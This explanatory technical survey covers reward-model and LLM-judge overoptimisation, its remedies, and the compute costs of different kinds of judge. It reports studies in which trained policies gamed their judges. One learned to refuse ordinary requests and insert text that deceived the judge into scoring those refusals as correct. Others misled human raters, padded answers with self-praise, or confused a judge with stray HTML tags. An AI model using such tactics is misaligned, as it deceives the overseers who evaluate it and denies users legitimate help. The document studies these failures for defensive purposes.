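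Written reasons are more useful than a score when someone disputes a single verdict and the reasons are easy to check. If a judge rejects an advert for exceeding 100 characters, anyone can count them. If the advert is within the limit, the count reveals a mistake that a score alone would have hidden. But even a correct reason doesn't prove that length decided the verdict.

A developer can combine the advantages of scores and written reasons by having the judge write a reason and a score for each criterion, then having a program add the scores. The overall verdict then has to follow from the criterion scores, and people can check the reason for each one. The judge may still decide on a winner first and adjust the scores to match, so a person or model that hasn't seen the overall verdict also needs to check each criterion.

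## Overoptimisation of a model trained against a judge

A judge that ranks a fixed set of responses well can still fail as a training reward, because the policy (here always the model being judged) learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

### Why selecting for a score also selects for its errors

Suppose three responses have true qualities of 7, 6 and 5, and a judge's errors on them are 0, +2 and −1. The judge scores them 7, 8 and 4 and picks the second, which wins only because the judge overrated it. Among 1,000 responses, the judge will almost certainly overrate some by a large amount, and the winner is likely to be one of them.

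Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let the score $s$ be the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the judge's errors have the same variance as the quality of the responses, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than the average response. If the errors have a quarter of that variance, it is on average 1.6 points better.

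In this simple case, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so something else must explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the judge's training data. Suppose the training answers had at most 300 words, and the longer ones were better. A judge that learned to reward length would score answers within that range correctly, but it would also give high scores to rambling answers of 3,000 words. Best-of-N rarely produces such answers because it only samples from the original model. Reinforcement learning can gradually come to produce them because each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

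Length can also mislead a judge within the range of its training data, because well-informed answers may tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed. Finally, a policy may produce text that manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

### The laws of 2022

Measuring overoptimisation with human ratings would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of these to train smaller scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold judge's score.

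They measured how far the policy had moved as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. Two formulas fitted the gold judge's score, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

A score of 0 means the policy is as good as it was at the start. The coefficient $\alpha$ represents the initial benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. Both depend on the reward model and the method, and the researchers found them by fitting the curves to data.

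For reinforcement learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the true reward peaks where its derivative, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, is zero. This gives $\log d=1$, so the true reward reaches its maximum of 1.36 at $d=2.72$. It returns to zero where $\log d=\alpha/\beta=2$, at $d=7.39$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5.00 | 25.0 | 0.98 |
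| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 |
| 10.00 | 100.0 | −1.51 |

The small reward model's own score generally keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the law for best-of-N using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning can't be exact for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

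Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.72 to 4.48 and raises the true reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

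### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods, such as DPO, train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods still overoptimise (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tests DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that were trained to summarise Reddit posts. Each combination of method and model size was trained at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with reference ones. Loosening the constraint improved the summaries up to a point and then made them worse. Under a loose constraint, most of the largest models did best within the first quarter of a single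 pass through the data. The smallest models overoptimised almost immediately, and IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two methods.

The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The best-of-N law, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so these results don't favour one law over the other.

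DPO-trained models can also exploit the length bias in preference data. Correcting for length changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimisation. Using fixed preference pairs therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the policy can still learn a misleading pattern from the pairs and rely on it too heavily.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges in training

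Liu, Yu and colleagues tested in March 2026 whether judges that write out their reasoning are harder to exploit. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, produced about 164,000 training examples by rating responses from Tulu 3, a public collection of preference data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these ratings. The non-reasoning judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) learned to predict the rating directly. The reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion) first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO.

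Each finished judge supplied the reward for training policies. The researchers trained the policies with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges hadn't seen. The gold judge then rated each policy's responses to 1,000 further prompts.

Policies eventually exploited all the non-reasoning judges they were trained against. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's ratings rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge led to a higher peak and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

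Liu and colleagues tried two remedies on the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. The first was a KL penalty with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the second was a rubric that the gold judge wrote for each prompt. Neither prevented the collapse.

Policies trained against the distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters did much better. They too came close to the maximum score from their own judge, but the gold judge's ratings also kept rising. Policies still exploited the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, although less severely than its non-reasoning counterpart.

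Reasoning alone did not prevent overoptimisation. When reasoning judges were trained with GRPO but without distillation, policies exploited them much as they had exploited the non-reasoning judges. The amount of reasoning also mattered. Policies exploited a judge trained on very short reasoning more severely than one trained on medium-length reasoning, and neither matched the judge trained on long reasoning.

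The table compares several judges. Agreement with the gold judge is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
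| 4B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge most often, but the model trained against it still exploited it. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in their agreement with the gold judge, yet only training against the distilled one led to rising ratings.

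A smaller experiment with pairwise judges gave the same result. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%. The Llama policy trained against the reasoning judge did well with the gold judge, while the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking.

### How the best policy got its high scores

The gold judge's ratings of the successful policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose quickly. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusals as correct.

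The researchers had expected some manipulation, and the judge's instructions already included a rule against it. They then rewrote the instructions to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. The policy trained against the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to o3 on both. It also used deceptive text, for example to make GPT-4.1 apply requirements that the user had never set.

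In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models incapable of this manipulation. The policy that learned it had only 8 billion parameters, yet it deceived much stronger judges. It found the attack through ordinary training against a smaller judge, without anyone designing it.

### What follows for using a model as the truth

A gold judge makes errors, and a smaller judge that learns from it will share some of them and add others of its own. When a policy exploits errors that only the smaller judge makes, its gold score falls and researchers can see the damage, but exploiting a shared error raises the gold score and looks like success. A rise in the gold score is therefore weak evidence of quality, although a fall is good evidence of a problem.

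This suggests a different reading of the main result. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gold judge's reasoning is better supervision for training a judge than its ratings alone. But a judge that learns to imitate that reasoning probably also copies more of the gold judge's weaknesses. Policies trained against distilled judges may then have kept gaining gold score partly by exploiting weaknesses that the two judges share. This clearly explains much of the gain for the Llama policy that the researchers inspected most closely. The other two policies did less well on Arena-Hard-V2, and we can't tell from their gold scores alone how much they really improved.

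Shared weaknesses might also help explain why Raychev and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in creative writing. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gave verdicts without reasoning, as did the Answer-Only judges, which led to better policies. In both studies, the judges that most resembled the gold judge were the most successful. When Raychev and colleagues checked their findings with a different judge model, the results were inconclusive overall.

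The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO and without distillation from the gold judge, and reasoning judges of this kind also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. One policy trained against such a judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A matching policy trained against an Answer-Only judge peaked at 961.

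The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. This is reasonable evidence that it can judge such stories, but little evidence of whether it can judge stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a similar model.

A second judge helps only if its errors are different. GPT-4.1 may not be an independent check on gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI developed both and both were deceived. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a milder version of the same problem. They deliberately gave a judge a bias, such as a bonus for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B against it. On instruction following, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But on the older Arena-Hard benchmark,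 which also relies on a judge model, it scored higher than the unbiased policy, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

### Tests against known answers

Mathematics problems need no gold judge because the correct answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school problems with rewards from judges that saw the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The judges had no special training, and the reward was based on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the answer was correct. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

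| Judge | Answers accepted by the judge | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. In one, a larger policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted this answer with a calibrated score of 0.82.

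As a control, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. This improved the policy with 1.5 billion parameters by 5.4 percentage points, whereas none of the judges produced a clear improvement. The smaller policy didn't improve clearly even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, although the large drops in the table can be.

Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were exploited less deeply. The rank correlation was −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Judge size did not reliably predict the depth of exploitation across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers newly accepted, out of those the judge did not already accept, ranged from 37% to 85%.

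Showing the judge the correct answer doesn't always prevent overoptimisation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a case in which the scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rose sharply while the policy's accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to confuse the judge with stray brackets and HTML tags.

### How quickly a policy finds a bias

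Wang, Hao and colleagues knew the judge's bias in their experiment, so they could measure when the policy started to exploit it. They tested four biases on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight cases, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

The policy began exploiting a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good responses. On general instructions, responses with certain favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good responses than in bad ones, and exploitation began only at step 478. This is probably because training reinforces every feature of a successful response, including those that did not contribute to its success.

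This makes length and confident wording particularly risky biases, since both often accompany good answers. It also means a short test run may miss a bias that the policy would learn to exploit later. In the two cases without exploitation, the favoured feature was rare in that kind of response, and the researchers suspect the policy needed more time.

### Tests with human raters

Human raters can check whether a policy's gains are real, but the evidence from them is mixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small blind comparison between a policy and the model it started from. By majority vote, the human raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. Four judge models, also by majority vote, preferred the trained policy in 63.3% and the original in 13.3%. People and models agreed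 that training had helped, although the human raters weren't experts.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people can be misled too. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known solutions were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems.

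The difference may lie in how hard the responses are to check. Even a brief human check would have shown that the Llama policy's refusals were useless. A subtle error in a program takes longer to find, and a hurried rater may do no better than a judge model. Wen and colleagues could measure the problem only because they had the correct answers.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same data, with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

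$$R=\bar{r}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar{r})^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from model $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four models score one response 2 and the fifth scores it 7, while all five score another response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean (3 against 2.5), but its lowest score is 2, and its variance of 4 reduces its reward to 1 when $\lambda=0.5$. Both cautious rules therefore give a higher reward to the second response, whose mean doesn't depend on one model's unusual score.

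The researchers used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, they found no overoptimisation with the cautious rules. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation.

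With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but removing it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's final quality. The ensemble therefore helped mainly by letting the policy move further from its starting point safely.

Errors that the models share limit these gains, as they do with averaged judges. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Even then, policies exploited errors that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as such an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score converges on whatever that biased average scores highest.

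*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a design that needs less compute, in which several scoring heads share one network and the lowest score is used as the reward. However, the heads are probably more likely to make the same mistakes than separate networks would, because they read the same hidden states.

An ensemble of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would probably still have rewarded the deceptive outputs of Liu and colleagues' Llama policy. Both models gave those outputs high scores, so the lower of the two scores would also have been high, and any penalty for disagreement would have been small.

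### KL penalties and early stopping

The evidence on KL penalties looks contradictory. They didn't prevent exploitation in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but they did in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, and a large enough penalty worked for Coste and colleagues. Gao and colleagues partly explain this with their finding that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

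A KL penalty heavily penalises strings of brackets and HTML tags, because they are very unlikely under the starting model, but it may have much less effect on fluent text that misleads a judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also tested a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which had increased when hacking began. The gradient penalty led to better final performance than the KL penalty, and allowed a weaker judge to do as well as a stronger one without the gradient penalty.

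Early stopping is simple and can prevent large losses. Stopping at the peak would have kept the 302 rating points that Raychev and colleagues' policy later lost. In the worked example for the 2022 law, it would have kept a true reward of 1.36, which falls to zero with further training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a practical version for models that answer questions about images. They save the policy every 100 steps and keep the version with the best average score on 15 benchmarks.

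Early stopping requires knowing where the peak is, however, and the training reward doesn't show it. Methods that build the stopping point into adjustable reward weights, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, also require this knowledge. Using a gold judge's ratings to decide when to stop can make things worse. The gold judge's ratings of the deceptive Llama policy kept rising, so stopping at the highest rating would have selected one of the policy's most deceptive versions.

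Stopping at the first sign of exploitation may be premature. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge began accepting many more wrong answers before the policy's accuracy on its training samples peaked. Accuracy on held-out problems is a better guide. Where that isn't available, a sudden rise in scores after a long period of slow progress is a good reason to read the outputs.

### Refreshing the judge

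Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's current outputs and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted true reward is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $d=2.72$, the reward is 1.36 with one stage, 2.30 with two and 3.24 with four. Each doubling of the number of stages adds 0.94, so each retraining helps less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. The formula is an extrapolation that Gao and colleagues didn't test by retraining reward models. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage, and it can't hold for very large $k$, because the predicted reward grows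 without limit.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes keeping a reward model up to date during training by giving it the policy's hidden states. In one case, a reward model had learned to favour responses that contained apologies. The policy's hidden states differed clearly between responses that exploited this preference and normal responses, so they may help a reward model detect exploitation.

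A retrained judge can only be as good as its new labels. If gpt-oss-120b had labelled the Llama policy's deceptive outputs, it would have marked them as excellent, and the retrained judge would have learned to reward them even more reliably. The new labels need to come from a source that the policy hasn't learned to deceive, such as people who have enough time to check the outputs.

### Giving the policy less to exploit

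Some criteria don't need a judge model. Yu and colleagues use a language model to extract a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and ordinary code to compare it with the correct value. The model that extracts the value isn't given the correct one, so it can't copy it. A judge model scores only the criteria that code can't check.

They tested the system with and without the code on responses designed to earn undeserved credit. It wrongly gave credit in 21.2% of cases without the code and 18.0% with it. For responses that never gave a final answer, the rate fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. Letting the extracting model see the correct answers raised the two rates to 22.4% and 15.7%. Every version was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so testing accuracy on those alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

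An error rate of 18.0% still leaves a policy many errors to exploit, but the policies trained with this system averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across the 15 benchmarks than those rewarded only for the final answer. They also kept improving for longer on many benchmarks.

Debate is another way to make exploitation harder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two copies of the policy argue before a weaker judge that doesn't change during training. The judge started with an accuracy of about 66%, and the policy soon surpassed it, so the judge couldn't work out every answer for itself. An opponent has a reason to point out a misleading argument that the judge would otherwise miss. This should help most when an error is easier to recognise once pointed out, as with the wrong sum in the picture problem.

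## Computing cost of training and running each kind of judge

The cost of a judge comes from its training labels, the computing time and memory needed to train it, the computation for each verdict and, if the judge supplies rewards, the hardware that runs it while another model trains. The number of verdicts often matters most, because a developer may train a judge once and then use it for millions of verdicts. A small difference in the cost of each verdict can then outweigh a large difference in training costs.

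### One pass or a thousand

A language model can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, so a scalar reward model needs only one forward pass to score a response. A reasoning judge processes the same text and then generates its judgment one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so each needs its own forward pass.

Suppose a judge has 8 billion parameters, the prompt and response total 1,000 tokens, and the judge writes another 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so reading and writing take about 16 trillion operations each. Writing the reasoning therefore doubles the arithmetic, but it increases the time far more. An A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so in theory it can read the text in about 0.05 seconds. To write each token, it has to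 load all 16 gigabytes of the model's weights from memory, which takes about 8 milliseconds, or about 8 seconds for 1,000 tokens.

Operators reduce the computing cost of each judgment by running many at once, because the GPU then loads the weights once for all of them. But each unfinished judgment takes up memory, which limits how many can run together. Commercial prices still reflect the difference between reading input and writing output. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic whose output tokens cost between 5 and 6.25 times as much as their input tokens.

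Longer reasoning can improve a judge, but the gains shrink as the reasoning gets longer. In a March 2026 experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths.

| Mean length of reasoning | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Agreement rose by 3.9 points per 100 tokens between the judges that wrote 43 and 200 tokens of reasoning, but by only 0.4 points per 100 tokens between 200 and 982. The judge with the shortest reasoning also had less training data (125,000 examples, against about 165,000), so length may not explain all of the first gain. A 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote no reasoning reached 87.8, more than the smaller judge reached with 200 tokens. On agreement alone, a larger judge that predicts scores directly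 looks like the better use of compute, but agreement poorly predicted what happened when policies trained against these judges.

Asking an untrained judge to reason may not help. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared two judge prompts on 300 best-of-N choices. When asked only for a score, the judge wrote 6 tokens and picked the best response 39% of the time. When told to think step by step, it wrote 287 tokens and picked the best response 35% of the time. The drop could be chance in a sample this size, but there was no sign that writing nearly 50 times as many tokens helped.

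### Labels and training time

Both kinds of judge can learn from the same labels. Reasoning judges that learn by imitation also need written reasoning, but Liu and colleagues didn't have to collect it separately, because gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before giving each rating. Human labellers would need more time to write a critique than to choose a response.

Some developers save on labels by using the model's own answers. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that checks a claim against a document by asking and answering questions about it. In one version, only 10% of the training claims had correct labels. For the rest, the majority verdict among eight sampled attempts served as the label. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 84.6% on nine benchmarks related to the training data, and from 69.8% to 69.7% on two unrelated ones. But with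 half the labels, accuracy on the unrelated benchmarks was only 65.0%, so the result at 10% may be partly luck. The method also depends on the model already being right more often than not, because otherwise the majority vote reinforces its mistakes.

Training time differs much more between the two kinds of judge. Liu and colleagues needed about 10 hours on eight A100s, or 80 A100-hours, for each supervised epoch (one pass through the training data). For GRPO, 100 steps took about 20 hours on 32 A100s, or 640 A100-hours. The table combines these figures with the number of epochs and steps that worked best.

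| Stage | Direct score predictor | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 1–2 epochs, 80–160 A100-hours | 2–3 epochs, 160–240 A100-hours |
| GRPO | None | 100–200 steps, 640–1,280 A100-hours |
| Total | 80–160 A100-hours | 800–1,520 A100-hours |

The real gap is probably wider, because the 80 hours are a single figure for judges of every size and both kinds, and an epoch should take less time when the examples contain no reasoning.

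Most of the reasoning judge's compute went to GRPO, which mainly reduced malformed judgments. Resampling malformed judgments instead might take less compute, but over millions of judgments it could take as much as the training it replaced. Some malformed judgments never stopped by themselves, so each would have run to the 4,096-token limit before it could be resampled.

### What has to fit in memory

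Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. With the widely used Adam optimiser, each trained parameter typically needs about 16 bytes, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 gigabytes for training and 16 for running.

PPO and GRPO both compare each reward with a baseline. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the baseline, while GRPO estimates it from the other responses to the same prompt and so trains only one model (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*). The table assumes that every model has 8 billion parameters.

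| Training run | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score predictor, supervised | Judge | None | 128 GB |
| RL-trained judge, GRPO with a KL penalty | Judge | Reference copy of the judge | 144 GB |
| Policy against a judge, GRPO with a KL penalty | Policy | Reference copy of the policy, judge | 160 GB |
| Policy against a judge, PPO with a KL penalty | Policy, critic | Reference copy of the policy, judge | 288 GB |

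These totals exclude the memory for the text being processed and for any separate copy of the model that generates samples. Training a judge by reinforcement learning on fixed labels takes little more memory than training a direct score predictor, because a program can look up the reward. The reference copy is also unnecessary without a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues and Roy Dipta and colleagues both trained without this penalty.

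GRPO uses extra samples in place of a critic. It typically draws eight responses per prompt, and if the reward comes from a judge, the judge has to assess all eight.

### Running a judge during another model's training

Liu and colleagues trained each policy for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on 64 A100s. Half of the GPUs trained the policy and the other half ran the reasoning judge. The run used about 7,680 A100-hours, 3,840 of them for the judge. Running the judge for one policy took between 2.5 and 4.8 times as many A100-hours as training the judge.

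We can estimate the GPU time per verdict from these figures. The batch size was 1,024, with eight responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, as it normally does in the training software used, each step needed 8,192 verdicts and the whole run needed about 9.8 million. Each verdict would then have taken about 1.4 A100-seconds, including any time the judge's GPUs spent waiting for the policy.

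A direct score predictor uses roughly a tenth of that compute. Xu and colleagues timed a pairwise predictor built on Llama-3.1-8B. On four A100s, it judged the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench in 107 seconds, reading each pair in both orders, which is 0.14 A100-seconds per pair. On RM-Bench it took 0.17 A100-seconds per pair.

### Comparing without judging every pair

A pointwise judge scores each response once, so eight responses need eight verdicts. A pairwise judge that compares every pair needs $N(N-1)/2$ verdicts for $N$ responses, or 28 for eight. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy against a pairwise judge, the run took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take a month, so they kept the experiment small. The increase from 8 verdicts to 28 accounts for a factor of 3.5. Each comparison also contains two responses, and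 a judge that reads every pair in both orders makes 56 comparisons instead of 28.

The extra comparisons don't always improve the choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found a large benefit from comparing responses when there were two, but the result reversed when the judge had to choose among four. GPT-4.1-mini used 199,087 tokens to score the responses to 100 prompts separately, and captured 26.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Comparing all six pairs took 478,549 tokens and captured 12.3%. In a pilot with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, comparing pairs doubled the tokens used and reduced the share from 79.8% to 68.6%. These samples are small, and 79.8% is far above the 21.0% that GPT-5 captured in the main benchmark, so the pilot may have been unusually easy. Still, developers should test pairwise judging on their actual task before paying for the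 extra tokens.

A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, only seven for eight responses, but the later rounds can't start until the earlier ones finish. It also gives little information about how the losers rank, which is a problem because GRPO needs a reward for every response. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes two methods that address this, both of which require more calls to the judge. ArenaRL first ranks the responses against a reference and uses that ranking to seed the tournament, while Tournament-GRPO runs several multi-round tournaments.

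*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each new response with up to three earlier ones: the current best, middle and worst. If responses finish one at a time, $N$ responses need $3N-6$ comparisons in total for $N \geq 3$, which grows much more slowly than the number of pairs.

| Responses | Separate scores | All pairs | Up to three opponents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
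| 8 | 8 | 28 | 18 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 42 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 90 |

Zhou and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results to account for which opponents each response beat. Raw win rates would be misleading because some responses face stronger opponents than others.

Zhou and colleagues also call the judge only when a simpler check gives GRPO no training signal. Their policy solves mathematics and coding problems, and a program checks whether each answer is right. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, GRPO can't learn from the program's verdicts, so the judge compares the reasoning instead. They report that this made training 27% to 41% faster and saved nearly half of the computation for generating responses, because the policy no longer had to generate new groups to replace those without a signal. The saving in generation does not count the judge's own computation.

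*RankBuffer* reuses old judgments by storing a few earlier responses to each prompt, called anchors, in order of quality. The judge places each new response among the anchors in one call. If several new responses fall between the same two anchors, one more call ranks them. During training, the method adds new anchors as the policy improves and removes those that no longer help separate the policy's responses.

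The policy, Qwen3-8B, was trained on 1,000 prompts with eight responses each, in four passes through the data. The judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered about 36,900 calls, whereas comparing all pairs would have needed about 112,000. The number of calls is an imperfect measure of computation, because each call includes the text of the anchors and averages about 2,400 tokens. The method used less than half as many total tokens as the strongest ranking method in the comparison and produced a policy of nearly equal quality. It also beat the best pointwise method by an average of 3.83 points over four benchmarks. However, the same model served as the judge in training and on all four benchmarks, so the policy may have gained some of those points by learning that judge's weaknesses.

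Some of the remaining computation looks avoidable. A version that took its first anchors from the policy's own responses and never changed them after the first pass used 32% fewer tokens and scored only 0.7 points lower. Removing the second call, which ranks responses given the same position, saved 16.5% of the tokens but lowered the score by 2.9 points.

### Calling a strong judge only when needed

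A developer can also use a judge that needs little compute for most pairs and send the rest to one that needs more. Xu and colleagues used their pairwise predictor as the first judge and DeepSeek-R1 as the second. They chose a pairwise model because Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary level, which makes uncertainty hard to define for a scalar model.

Their method measures how far a pair lies from the training data:

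$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

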